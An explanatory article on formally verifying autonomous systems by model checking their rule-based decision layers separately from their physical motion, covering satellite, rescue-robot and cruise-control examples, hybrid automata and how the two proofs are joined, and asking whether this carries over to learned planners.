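# Model checking an autonomous system's decisions separately from its physical motion, and whether this works for learned planners

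## Why check decisions and physical motion separately?

Autonomous systems are machines that choose what to do and when, such as satellites, driverless cars, unmanned aircraft and rescue robots. Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically that such a machine cannot misbehave in some stated way, whereas testing only samples its behaviour. Proof is hard because the software makes discrete choices, such as aborting a manoeuvre or changing lane, while the machine moves continuously, as described by differential equations. One approach is to check the choices and the motion with different kinds of tools, then combine the results by deduction.

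*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small satellite flying in formation in low Earth orbit. A ground station sees the satellite for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass, so it has to deal with many faults alone. It has thrusters on three axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines. If a line ruptures, its pressure drops, and the satellite can switch the thruster to the other line.

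The lowest layer of the software consists of feedback controllers, which repeatedly measure where the satellite is, compare that with the planned path and adjust the thrust. The top layer is the *decision layer*, which chooses among discrete actions or goals. A translator between them (Dennis and colleagues call it an abstraction engine) turns measurements into statements that are either true or false. These statements, called *interface predicates*, are the decision layer's only information about the physical world.

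Suppose the x thruster is running on its first fuel line and the pressure falls below 1. The translator makes the predicate "x is broken" true, so the decision layer never handles the pressure reading itself. Because the thruster is broken and the first line is in use, a rule in the decision layer issues a command to change line. The translator turns the command into valve settings, and the controllers continue flying the path. If the second line fails too, a different rule makes the decision layer abort the manoeuvre and notify the satellite that leads the formation.

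A cruise control in the same paper has an even smaller interface. Its decision-making part receives four predicates (it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, the driver is braking) and can send three commands (accelerate, brake, hold speed).

According to Fisher, Dennis and Webster's *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, many robots, aircraft and satellites have this layered structure. They use logic to check the decisions, mathematical analysis and simulation for the controllers, and tests in real conditions for the hardware. They also observe that the decision layer rarely bases a choice on the exact value of a sensor. It responds to an alert that some value has crossed a threshold, and the alert is usually a yes or a no. The case for checking decisions separately depends heavily on that observation, which fits decision layers written by hand because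 people like to write rules about "broken" and "safe", but is not guaranteed to hold for learned ones.

### Searching every execution

A *state* gives the value of every variable at one moment. A *transition* is a step from one state to another, and an *execution* is a chain of transitions that starts in an initial state. For the cruise control, a state might consist of the four predicates and the latest command. That makes 2⁴ × 3 = 48 possible states, few enough to draw on paper.

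*Model checking* automatically searches all executions of a finite model or program for a violation of a logical property. The simplest checkers start from the initial states, follow every transition out of them, record each new state, and repeat from the new states until they find no more. If a checker finds a violation, it returns the execution that led there, called a *counterexample*. If it finishes without finding a violation, the property holds for every execution, including those no tester would think to try.

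The properties come from temporal logic, where two operators do most of the work. □p, read "always p", means that p holds at every moment from now on. ◇p, read "eventually p", means that p holds at some moment, now or later. "Never accelerate when it is unsafe" becomes

□(accelerate → safe)

This is a *safety property*: something bad never happens. One finite execution is enough to refute it. "If the x thruster breaks, the satellite eventually changes line or aborts" becomes

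□(x broken → ◇(line changed or aborted))

This is a *liveness property*, meaning that something good must eventually happen. No finite execution can refute it, because the good thing could still happen later. In a finite system, the checker looks for an execution that enters a loop and repeats it forever without the good thing happening.

Exhaustive search is hard to scale because each extra true-or-false variable doubles the number of possible states, so 10 variables give about a thousand and 40 give about a trillion. This is called *state explosion*. A common remedy is *over-approximation*: checking a simplified model that allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. A model of the satellite might leave out fuel pressure and let "x is broken" switch between true and false at any moment. The model would still include everything the real satellite can do, but also impossible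 behaviour, such as a fuel line that repeatedly bursts and repairs itself. If the model can never violate a requirement, neither can the satellite. But a violation in the model may be a *spurious counterexample*, one that the real system could never produce, so someone has to check whether it is real.

### Putting the motion into the model

The traditional approach to a *hybrid system*, one that combines discrete switching with continuous dynamics, is to put both into a single model, the *hybrid automaton*. Henzinger, in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, illustrates it with a thermostat. There are two modes, Off and On, and one continuous variable, the temperature x. Three kinds of condition define the behaviour:

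- A *flow condition* gives the differential equation for each mode. In Off, the temperature falls according to ẋ = −0.1x. In On, it rises according to ẋ = 5 − 0.1x.
- A *jump condition* states when a switch may happen. The heater may come on once x is below 19, and may go off once x is above 21.
- An *invariant condition* states how long the system may stay in a mode. It may stay in Off only while x is at least 18, and in On only while x is at most 22.

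The run starts in Off at 20 degrees. The jump and invariant conditions together require the heater to come on between 19 and 18 degrees, but they do not fix the exact temperature.

A state is now a mode plus a real number, so there are infinitely many states. *Reachability analysis* therefore works with sets of states, and computes a set that contains every state the system can reach. *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard algorithm. The algorithm starts with the initial states, adds the states the system can reach by letting time pass, then adds those it can reach by a jump, and alternates these two steps until the set stops growing.

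This is easy to do by hand for the thermostat. Starting from 20 degrees in Off, the temperature can fall as low as 18. The heater can come on at any temperature below 19, so the temperature in On can be anything from 18 to 22. The heater can then go off at any temperature above 21, so on the second visit to Off the range is also 18 to 22. Another round adds no new temperatures, which proves that the temperature always stays between 18 and 22.

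Doyen and colleagues report that the computation needed to analyze a system generally rises sharply with the number of continuous variables, and that analysts have to approximate when the dynamics are complex. The geometry can require a lot of computation even when the rates of change do not depend on the variables' current values. The usual method has to convert between describing a shape by its faces and describing it by its corners, and a cube in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners.

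### Where the single model strains

In the earlier example, the first visit to Off covered 18 to 20 degrees and the second covered 18 to 22, because the second began at the temperature where On had ended. The region the system can reach in one mode depends on the modes before it. Dennis and colleagues' main objection to using hybrid automata for complex decision-making is that, in general, nobody can check a few modes alone, because the values on entry are unknown until the search has covered the rest. And if an engineer changes one rule, earlier results may no longer apply.

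That objection needs some qualifying, because a hybrid model can be split into parts if somebody supplies bounds on what passes between them. *Component-based CPS Verification*, by Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, separates a robot from a moving obstacle, and a leading car from the car behind it. Its contracts require that a value passed between the parts stays within some region, changes by no more than some amount, or changes no faster than some rate. Checking decisions and motion separately follows the same idea but splits the model at the interface predicates.

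Another limit is that the safety question is decidable for only narrow classes of hybrid automata, where *decidable* means that some algorithm always stops with the right answer. One such class is timed automata, whose continuous variables are all clocks running at the same speed. Another allows each variable to change at any rate within fixed bounds (a tank might drain at 2 to 4 centimetres a second), provided the variable is reset to a value independent of its old one whenever the bounds change. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) showed that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, to a timed automaton makes the problem undecidable.

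Even the thermostat lies outside both classes, because its temperature carries over from one mode to the next. So does any car that keeps its speed when it switches from accelerating to braking. The search on the thermostat still stopped after a few steps, and searches on much larger systems often stop too, but no general method guarantees that they will. Doyen and colleagues note that if the discrete and continuous parts have no influence on each other, the system splits into separate continuous systems, and reachability becomes decidable for some linear differential equations. Real decision layers do influence the motion, but only through a few channels.

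Decision logic is also hard to express as conditions on an automaton's edges. Henzinger and colleagues give an example in which one edge, with a condition of the form "(P or Q) and (R or S)", stands for four separate edges. An edge whose condition had ten such brackets would stand for 1,024. Linear hybrid automata, the class that tools such as HyTech and PHAVer accept, allow only conjunctions of linear inequalities. Dennis and colleagues point out that reasoning that should take one step then becomes a chain of transitions, and that the tool may split each mode along the way into several regions.

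How serious this problem is depends on the tool. *Verification of Linear Hybrid Systems with Large Discrete State Spaces* (Althaus, Beber and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes modes, which determine the physics, from other discrete variables, which record such things as the health of a component or the status of a neighbouring controller. Decision layers contain many of these other variables. If the thermostat had ten health flags, a tool that lists each combination would have to handle 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 modes, though the physics would still have only two. Althaus and colleagues agree that such tools do not scale to large discrete state spaces. Their own method represents both the discrete and continuous parts symbolically, using formulas that each stand for many states. It proved safety for models with 23 continuous variables and 2⁷¹ discrete states, and with 9 continuous variables and 2²⁷¹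 discrete states.

Those results show that hybrid model checking can handle complicated decisions, but they don't remove the restriction on the physics. In a linear hybrid automaton, a variable's rate of change may not depend on the current value of any variable. Even "position changes at the rate given by speed" breaks that rule, so an analyst has to over-approximate it.

A hybrid automaton also makes an awkward language for writing flight software, because it describes the computer and the physical world together. Engineers write the software in another language and the tool verifies a model of it, so errors in the program that are absent from the model go undetected. For the decision layer alone, some model checkers avoid this problem by searching all executions of the actual code, though they are typically much slower than checkers that work on a model.

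### Leaving the decisions out instead

People who prove things about hybrid systems have a simplification of their own. They keep the physics and replace the decision logic with free choice among permitted actions. The cruise-control proof of Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, is a good specimen. The leading car may choose any acceleration its engine and brakes allow. The car behind may always brake, may stay put if it is standing still, and may choose any acceleration whatever if this condition holds:

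x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

Here x is position and v is speed, with subscripts f for the follower and l for the leader. A is the greatest possible acceleration, b and B are the weakest and strongest full braking that any car might have, and ε is the longest reaction time. The left side is the follower's stopping point in the worst case, where it accelerates at A for the whole reaction time, covering εv_f + Aε²/2, and then brakes at only b from the higher speed v_f + Aε. The right side is the leader's stopping point if it brakes at B. With both cars at 30 metres per second, A = 2, b = 5, B = 8 (in metres per second squared) and ε = 0.5 seconds, the follower needs a gap of just over 55 metres.

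Loos and colleagues used these rules to prove that cars on a straight highway never collide, for any number of cars and lanes, even as cars merge and leave. The proof over-approximates the decision layer by letting it choose any permitted action. It therefore covers every decision layer that stays within those actions, and still holds if the software is replaced with another version that does so.

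Dennis and colleagues object that a model with free choice contains states the real system would never enter, because the decision layer would have ruled them out. For example, a satellite in such a model may keep firing a thruster through a burst fuel line, which gives the analyst a false alarm. The problem is worse for liveness properties, because a car that may always brake may brake forever, and the model therefore cannot be used to prove that it ever reaches the speed limit.

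The free-choice proof also doesn't show that the real decision layer stays within the permitted actions. Dennis and colleagues took up the same example. They wrote a cruise control with goals and the lane rules of the UK highway code, and model-checked its code to show that it accelerates only when the predicate "safe" is true. Their check assumes that "safe" is correct, just as the physical proof assumes that the decisions are. But their paper reprints the condition above without the term εv_f. With the same figures, that version would permit a gap of about 34 metres instead of 55, and checking the decision layer alone could not reveal the error.

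### When nobody wrote the rules

Checking a decision layer this way is practical because a person wrote it as rules over a few predicates. Machine learning can also produce decision layers. A *policy* is a function from states or observations to actions. The satellite's rules are a policy short enough to fit on a page. Researchers often train policies in a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, usually with a numerical reward for each step. These probabilities do not depend on earlier history. For example, changing the fuel line might cure the fault with probability 0.98 and fail with probability 0.02. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, and if the model is finite, a checker can compute the probability of ever reaching a bad state. To do so, it needs the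 policy's action in every reachable state.

When the policy is a neural network, finding that out for whole sets of states becomes a problem in itself. A *feed-forward* network passes numbers from inputs to outputs without loops. Each unit takes a weighted sum z of the numbers that reach it, and a *ReLU* unit (short for rectified linear unit) then outputs max(0, z). Imagine a toy cruise control with two inputs, the gap g to the car ahead in tens of metres and the closing speed c in metres per second, and two hidden units:

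h₁ = max(0, g − 2c) and h₂ = max(0, 2c − g)

The score for "accelerate" is h₁, the score for "brake" is h₂ + 1, and the car takes the action with the higher score. At a gap of 50 metres and a closing speed of 1, the scores are 3 and 1, so the car accelerates. At the same gap and a closing speed of 3, the scores are 0 and 2, so it brakes. The scores reduce to the rule that the car accelerates exactly when g − 2c is greater than 1.

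That algebra is easy with two units. Each ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its weighted sum. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, so state explosion returns inside the decision layer. The toy network also takes the gap and the speed directly as inputs instead of a predicate "safe", so it lacks the thin interface that made separate checking attractive.

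A *learned planner* is a decision layer that chooses using a trained model, such as this kind of network or a language model, instead of written rules. To what extent can we still verify decisions and motion separately with a learned planner? Where this is possible, what do the proofs cover, and how large a planner can they handle?

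## How is a hand-written decision layer model checked on its own?

Dennis and colleagues write the decision layer as a *rational agent*, a program that keeps explicit reasons for its choices. It stores *beliefs* and *goals*. A belief is an entry in a list of statements that the program currently treats as true, though the statement may be false. A goal is a statement the program is meant to make true, and an *intention* is a goal for which it has already selected a plan.

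The program is written in Gwendolen, one of several languages built around beliefs, goals and plans. Most of it consists of plans, each with a trigger (usually a new belief or goal), a guard (conditions on the agent's beliefs) and a body (the steps to carry out). In the satellite's plan for switching fuel lines, "x is broken" is the trigger, "the first line is in use" is the guard and the command to change line is the body. If several plans share a trigger, the interpreter tries them in order and runs the first one whose guard holds.

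### A robot that searches nine squares

The paper's simplest example is a rescue robot that looks for a person buried under rubble. The area is a 3-by-3 grid, and the robot's sensor detects the person only when both are in the same square. The robot starts with the goal of being able to leave.

Two rules derive new beliefs from old ones. The area is empty if the robot believes that every square is empty. A square is unchecked if the robot is somewhere else and does not yet believe that the square is empty or that it contains a person. The plans for the goal are then, in order:

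1. If the robot has no location yet, it goes to an unchecked square.
2. If there is no person in its square and other squares are unchecked, it marks its square as empty and goes to one of the others.
3. If there is no person in its square and no other square is unchecked, it marks its square as empty.
4. If there is a person in its square, it records that it has found someone.
5. If the area is empty, it records that it can leave.

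Another plan responds to "found" by sending the location to a second robot, which lifts rubble. The searching program's only outside input is a predicate indicating whether the sensor detects a person. It computes everything else itself, including its own location.

### Running the program on every input

To check this program, Dennis and colleagues replace the physical world with a small stand-in written in Java. Whenever the robot requests perceptions, the stand-in randomly returns either "there is a person here" or nothing. Run normally, this would be a crude simulator, but the model checker explores both outcomes of each random choice.

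The stand-in for the sensor does not model a person, so it may report someone in one square and then someone else in the next. It therefore over-approximates the sensor. If the robot visits the nine squares in a fixed order, the first sighting can come in any of them or never, which gives ten cases up to the first sighting.

The checker is AJPF (Agent Java Pathfinder), part of a package called MCAPL. It extends Java Pathfinder, a special version of the virtual machine that executes Java programs. Java Pathfinder can save the program's state where execution can branch, run one branch to the end, then return to that state and run the other. Gwendolen's interpreter is itself a Java program, so AJPF can run the actual agent code on the actual interpreter. With several agents, a scheduler keeps a list of the active ones, and the checker can branch on which goes next (*Model Checking AORTA*, 2015).

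AJPF also converts the property into a small automaton and runs it alongside the program. Each state in the search therefore pairs the program's state with a record of which parts of the property are still unresolved. The satellite state counts below refer to these pairs, so a longer property can raise the count even when the program stays the same.

### Checking beliefs instead of facts

Besides □ and ◇, the properties use operators that look inside the agent. B p means that the agent believes p. The main property for the searching robot is

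□(B can leave → (B found ∨ B area empty))

AJPF proved automatically that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty.

A programmer could easily write a version that fails, for example by putting the fifth plan first and making its guard "no square is unchecked". This guard is not equivalent to "the area is empty", though it sounds like it, because the robot's own square never counts as unchecked. On reaching the ninth square, the robot would conclude that it could leave before it had recorded whether anyone was there, and the checker would return that execution as a counterexample.

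AJPF also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in every square:

□¬B human → (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))

The full formula lists all nine squares, because AJPF's property language has no way to write "for every square". A larger grid therefore needs a longer property as well as a longer search.

This property can hold even if the robot never moves. The program adds the belief that the robot is in a new square just before it sends the command to move there, so a robot whose motors had seized would still come to believe that it had visited all nine squares.

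Dennis and colleagues make this trade deliberately and in general. They replace □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □B ¬bad, which they describe as the agent never believing that something bad happens. That description actually matches a different formula, □¬B bad. An agent with no belief about "bad" either way satisfies □¬B bad but violates □B ¬bad. AJPF can check only □¬B bad, because its language allows B only in front of a simple statement with no "not" inside it. For liveness properties, they likewise replace ◇good with ◇B good.

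They gain a check that needs no model of the physical world. Any such model contains assumptions, and they argue that these end up hidden in the model's code, where even its builders may lose track of them. They also point out that the decision layer often replaces a human pilot or operator. A natural question for certification is therefore whether it would make the same choice as that person given the same information, which is a question about beliefs and decisions. However, the result covers only the agent's choices, not their effects. To conclude anything about the real robot, somebody has to add assumptions about its sensors and motors and reason from there.

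A belief property can also hold trivially. If no plan or predicate can add "bad" to the agent's beliefs, □¬B bad is true however badly the machine behaves. Properties that tie an action to a belief are harder to satisfy trivially. For example, the cruise-control agent must accelerate only if it believes that doing so is safe, so the property fails if the agent accelerates without that belief.

Sometimes model checking cannot prove even that the agent will eventually hold a particular belief. The lifting robot keeps removing rubble until its sensor reports that the person is clear, and in the stand-in world that report might never come. Dennis and colleagues therefore prove a property about the robot's intentions: if it believes there is a person at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free. AJPF has similar operators for the agent's goals, its last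 action, and what is perceptible in the environment, whether or not the agent has noticed it.

### Working out what can reach the satellite

The rescue robot has a single input, so listing the possibilities is trivial. The satellite takes more work, but the translator's code uses a special symbol wherever it adds or removes an interface predicate. Dennis and colleagues read through the code and listed every predicate marked in this way. There are four groups:

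- The satellite is close to a given position in the formation (8 possible values, one of which is "none").
- A given thruster is broken (3 thrusters).
- A given thruster is using its first or second fuel line (3 × 2).
- A plan is available for reaching a given position (8 positions).

The path-planning software generates a name for each plan it calculates, so nobody can list the names in advance. But the decision layer passes each name on without examining it, so a single placeholder can stand for all of them.

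This gives 25 on-off predicates. The stand-in for the satellite generates a new set of predicates each time the agent acts, and the checker tries every combination. Varying all 25 would produce 2²⁵ (about 34 million) branches at every action, so Dennis and colleagues varied only a few in each experiment. They also assumed that reasoning takes no time, so nothing changes between one action and the next.

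Both restrictions weaken the result because the stand-in no longer over-approximates the world. A real satellite could receive a predicate that the experiment left out, or receive one while the agent was still reasoning. The paper does list the permitted inputs next to each result.

### What the satellite checks proved

Dennis and colleagues ran the checks on a MacBook with a dual-core 2.8 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory. The numbers of combinations below follow from the inputs they list.

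| What can go wrong | On-off predicates | Combinations per action | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thruster can break | 2 | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
| The x thruster can break | 4 | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any of the three thrusters can break | 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The property proved is different in each of the three rows. With no failures, the proof shows that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position in the middle of a line, assuming that every request for a plan produces one and that carrying out a plan leads the agent to believe it has arrived. The formula includes these assumptions on the left of an implication, so executions that break them cannot refute it.

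When the x thruster can break, the agent still eventually believes that the satellite is in position, but the formula has to include two more assumptions. The first is that changing the fuel line eventually makes the agent believe that the thruster works again, and the second is that a broken thruster never leads to an abort.

The check with three thrusters took the longest and proved a weaker property, that the satellite eventually believes either that it is in position or that a thruster is broken. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove the stronger property here too, but adding the provisos for the other two thrusters made the automaton for the property too large to build in a reasonable time.

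They also checked a leader agent, which assigns positions to four satellites and whose only input is messages. They worked out the possible messages by reading the other agents' code, so the results do not cover corrupted messages or messages from an unknown sender. Proving that the leader eventually believes the satellites have formed a line took 1,381 states and about 18 minutes. Proving that it can then move them from a square into a line took 3,333 states and 1 hour 5 minutes. They left thruster failures out of these checks to save time.

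It is easy to prove the wrong property, as one of the leader's formulas shows. The paper describes the property as the leader never believing that it has assigned a satellite to two positions at once, but the printed formula only requires that if satellite 1 is on the left, it is not both in the middle and on the right. A leader that put the satellite on the left and in the middle would satisfy that formula. Replacing "and" with "or" would fix this, and the paper's next formula, about two satellites sharing a position, uses "or".

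The bugs it found are the best evidence that the method is useful. The satellite software was already working when the checking began. Its developers had tested it in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that inserted hardware failures at specified points, and on physical satellites in a test facility, where they pushed the satellites off course by hand. Model checking still found cases the program did not handle, in which information changed unusually fast. In one, a thruster broke after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre. In another, the satellite repaired a thruster and then received a report that the thruster had broken again. Dennis and colleagues added plans to handle these cases.

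It makes sense that testing missed these cases, because a tester has to think of making a thruster fail at exactly the wrong moment, whereas the checker tries a failure at every action. A gap like this can be serious in Gwendolen because, as Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher explain in *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification*, if the interpreter finds no applicable plan, the program can enter a tight loop in which it stops reading its sensors. The satellite paper does not give the total number of bugs found or estimate how likely they were to occur in orbit, so it is hard to say how much safer the repairs made the satellite.

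### Why the checks take so long

With eight predicates, five actions in a row allow 256⁵ sequences of inputs, or about a trillion. Many of these sequences leave the agent with the same beliefs and goals, and the checker avoids most of the work by exploring each state only once. This is how the search with three thrusters could finish after 16,609 states.

The search took over an hour to cover 16,609 states, a small number for a model checker, or between three and four states a second. Dennis and colleagues call the technology "actually very *slow*" and describe its speed as their most urgent problem. AJPF may have to execute a large amount of Java code between one state and the next, because it runs an interpreter for the agent language inside a virtual machine that itself runs inside an ordinary one.

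The time needed per state also depends on how much reasoning the agent does. Checking the rescue robot's property about leaving took 52 states and 31 seconds on a 3 by 3 grid, and 187 states and 14 minutes on a 6 by 6 grid. The number of states less than quadrupled, but the time rose about 27-fold because the interpreter had to apply the rules for "unchecked" and "area empty" to many more squares. A faster search algorithm would do little to reduce the time spent applying these rules.

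### Attempts to speed it up

One idea is to let AJPF generate the states and leave the rest to a faster tool. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* (2018), made AJPF export its graph of states to SPIN, a mature model checker that compiles its search into C. They tried six increasingly long properties of the satellites' leader agent. For a single property, exporting made almost no difference:

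| Property | AJPF alone | AJPF generating the graph | SPIN checking it | AJPF and SPIN together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s | 11 min 21 s |
| Fifth | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s | 22 min 10 s |
| Sixth | ran out of stack memory | 22 min 3 s | 24 s | 22 min 27 s |

Nearly all the time is spent generating the graph, which SPIN does not speed up, so the saving comes from reusing the graph. The sixth property includes every statement that appears in the other five, so its graph could be used to check all six. On these figures, generating it once and running SPIN six times would take about 23 minutes, whereas AJPF alone needed 80 minutes for the first five properties and could not check the sixth.

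One drawback is that a graph that has to serve for any property must be complete, whereas AJPF can abandon a branch as soon as p becomes true when it checks a property of the form "eventually p". Another is that anyone seeking certification for a safety-critical system may have to get two tools approved.

Dennis, Fisher and Webster also exported graphs to PRISM, a checker that computes probabilities. This helped more by widening the range of properties they could check than by saving time. In their example, an unmanned aircraft has a radar that detects an impending collision 90% of the time. The property compares what is perceptible in the environment with what the aircraft does, so failing to detect an impending collision counts as a failure. It would not count if the property mentioned only the aircraft's beliefs. PRISM calculated that the aircraft takes evasive action with probability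 0.9. This is the same figure they had put in for the radar, so the result tests the translation more than it shows anything new about aircraft. The largest of these graphs had 408 states, and AJPF generated it in 19 seconds.

*Slicing* shortens the slow part of the check by deleting code that cannot affect the property. Winikoff and colleagues draw a graph of which steps can lead to or influence which others. They remove plans that the agent can never reach, mark the steps that could affect the property, and replace the remaining steps with one that does nothing. They tested this on the satellite, using the property that earlier took 1 hour 18 minutes. On an iMac with a 3.2 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory, slicing cut the search from 117,554 states to 67,670, and the time from about 38 minutes to about 27. An older slicing method, which can only keep or delete whole plans, made no difference.

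A 29% saving helps but does not change what is feasible. Winikoff and colleagues also had not yet proved that their slicing preserves the truth of the property, and they did some of the steps by hand. A mistake in the slicing could delete the code that contains the bug.

Their unsliced run checked roughly 50 states a second. It covered about seven times as many states as the original check of the same property, in half the time. The newer computer must account for some of the speedup, and changes to the program and the checker may account for the rest.

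*Verification-driven design and programming of autonomous robots* (Izzo, 2017) verifies an agent program by translating it into a PRISM model, without running the program. Izzo made the agent language, LISA, simpler than its predecessors so that software could translate programs directly, and designed it to keep the model small. The model includes the probabilities of events in the environment. Izzo demonstrated LISA on a simulated vessel that finds and disposes of sea mines. Engineers have to accept a more limited language, and the proof depends on the translator being correct, a kind of dependence that AJPF was designed to avoid.

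MCAPL remains in use. *The MCAPL Framework*, released by the University of Manchester in July 2024, still combines AJPF with Gwendolen, a variant of Gwendolen for hybrid autonomous systems, and other agent languages. The project's code repository, *mcapl*, also lists a version of Gwendolen for ethical reasoning, as well as verification for agents written in a form of Python.

The largest of these AJPF runs is Winikoff and colleagues' check of the unsliced satellite program, with 35 plans and 117,554 states (just under 2¹⁷), though others may have run larger checks since. Althaus and colleagues' symbolic method handled far more states, but it works on models, while AJPF checks the program itself.

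## How are the two analyses joined into one guarantee?

Model checking the decision layer yields statements about an agent's beliefs and actions. Engineers use *assume-guarantee reasoning* to extend these results to a real satellite or car. Suppose a model checker shows that the agent satisfies "A implies P", where A is a condition on the agent's surroundings. If a separate analysis shows that the controllers and sensors satisfy A, the whole system satisfies P. A and P together form a *contract*, under which the agent guarantees P whenever A holds.

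For the satellite, A includes the condition that carrying out a plan eventually leads the agent to believe it has arrived. P is that the agent eventually believes it is holding its position. Dennis and colleagues leave it to control engineers to establish A. Because P is still about a belief, they also need the sensor analysis to show that whenever the agent believes the satellite is in the middle of the line, it is there.

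The guarantee depends on which inputs the checker varied. If it tried every sequence of inputs, it covered the agent's side of any real execution, whatever the sensors report. "A implies P" is therefore true of the real execution, and if A is also true, P follows. If the checker varied only a few inputs, as it did for the satellite, A must also include the condition that the other inputs never change.

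### From believing to finding

The model check of the rescue robot showed that if it never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in every square. Dennis and colleagues turn this into a result about a real person by adding these assumptions:

- **Correct sensors:** the robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
- **Correct movement:** the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
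- **Stationary person:** the person stays in one square throughout.

The conclusion is that the robot eventually finds the person, meaning both are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the person.

Suppose the person is in square (1,2) and the robot never believes it sees anyone. The model check shows that the robot at some moment believes it is in (1,2). Because its movement is correct, it really is there, and so is the person, who has not moved. Correct sensors then make the robot believe it sees someone, which contradicts the assumption. So at some moment the robot does believe it sees a person, and because its sensors are correct, the person is in its square.

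The Logics Workbench, an automatic theorem prover, proved this for the 3-by-3 grid. The proof fails without the third assumption, because a person who can move might crawl from an unsearched square into one the robot has already ruled out.

The same method can join results about two agents without searching the robots' combined states. AJPF, the checker that runs the agents' code, can show separately that the searching robot sends a message when it finds someone and that the lifting robot frees the person when it receives one. If messages always arrive, then whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free.

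The correct-movement assumption is false for any robot that takes time to move. The program updates its belief about the robot's position before the robot moves, so the belief is wrong until the robot arrives. The theorem is still valid, but it doesn't apply to such a robot. A weaker assumption would be enough, namely that the robot always arrives before the agent next reads the sensor. This would require a proof about the motors, because an agent that reads the sensor too early could mark a square as empty when the robot hasn't been there.

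### When the step is sound

Each predicate has to mean the same thing in both analyses, though sometimes only one kind of error matters. A cruise control must never receive "safe" when the gap is too short. If it fails to receive "safe" when the gap is long enough, the car drives more cautiously than necessary but does not crash. For the rescue robot, both kinds of error matter, because a missed person stays buried and a false sighting ends the search early.

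The two analyses also have to use compatible assumptions about time. AJPF has no clock, and reasoning was modelled as instantaneous in the satellite checks. An analysis of motion usually depends on deadlines, so somebody has to show that sensing, reasoning and acting together are fast enough to meet them.

Finally, the assumptions must not support each other in a circle. For example, two robots' programs might both satisfy "if the other robot eventually sends a message, I eventually send one". Both satisfy this even if neither robot ever sends anything, so it doesn't follow that any message will be sent. Circular assumptions can be harmless for safety properties if both components start safely and each behaves safely for one more step whenever the other has behaved safely so far, because then neither can be the first to fail.

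### Cruise control from both sides

The cruise control is the best example because both halves of the proof exist. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to prove

□(accelerate → B safe)

Loos and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to show that cars never collide if they obey a rule based on a distance formula. Dennis and colleagues used that formula to define "safe", and model checking showed that the agent accelerates only if it believes "safe". The check covered 7,127 states in about 7 minutes.

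The formula follows from the worst case described earlier, in which the follower accelerates at A for the whole reaction time ε and then brakes at b. A car that brakes at b from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. The follower starts braking at a speed of v_f + Aε, so it then needs

(v_f + Aε)²/(2b) = v_f²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv_f)

Adding the distance it covered before braking, εv_f + Aε²/2, gives a total of

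v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f)

The leader needs v_l²/(2B) to stop. Requiring the follower to stop behind the leader gives the condition stated earlier.

Comparing stopping points is enough because the leader's assumed braking B is at least as strong as the follower's b. The gap therefore cannot reach zero and then grow again before the cars stop.

The KeYmaera proof also uses an *invariant*, a condition that stays true throughout. Here the invariant is that the follower is behind the leader and would stop behind it if both cars started braking now. Loos and colleagues proved that if this is true at the start and the follower obeys the rule, it remains true. Their model treats cars as points, so a real system has to add the length of a car.

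The term εv_f is the one missing from Dennis and colleagues' paper, in both the preprint and the journal version. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with A = 3, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. (The example in the first section used A = 2.) The gaps required are then:

| Condition | Gap |
|---|---|
| Both cars start braking at once (the invariant) | 33.75 m |
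| Formula as printed by Dennis and colleagues | 34.35 m |
| Formula proved by Loos and colleagues | 58.35 m |

The printed formula allows only 60 centimetres more than the invariant, although the follower travels 15 metres in half a second even if it doesn't accelerate.

At a gap of 40 metres, the correct rule requires the follower to brake immediately. It then stops within 90 metres, and even if the leader brakes as hard as it can, the leader stops 96.25 metres ahead of where the follower began. The printed rule allows the follower to accelerate instead. If it does so just as the leader brakes hard, it needs 114.6 metres to stop, so it hits the stationary leader about 4.1 seconds later, at roughly 49 kilometres per hour.

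The omission may be only a typo, and the software may have used the right formula. But neither tool would reveal an error in the software's calculation. AJPF treats "safe" as a true-or-false input, and KeYmaera proves that the right formula prevents collisions but doesn't check that the code computes it correctly from sensor readings. The code therefore needs its own verification.

The agent's half of the proof is also incomplete. When the distance is too short, Loos and colleagues' rule requires a moving follower to brake at b or harder, but the property proved with AJPF only forbids accelerating. An agent that kept a steady speed at a distance of 40 metres would satisfy that property and could still crash. Joining the two proofs also requires showing that the agent brakes whenever it does not believe "safe".

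The printed program has a plan for automatic braking, but it runs only when the belief "safe" is lost. A car that starts 40 metres behind another, with both at 30 metres per second, never holds that belief, so the plan never runs and the program waits. Loos and colleagues' proof allows a car to start there, but only if it then brakes. Adding a plan that brakes at start-up unless the car is safe would fix this.

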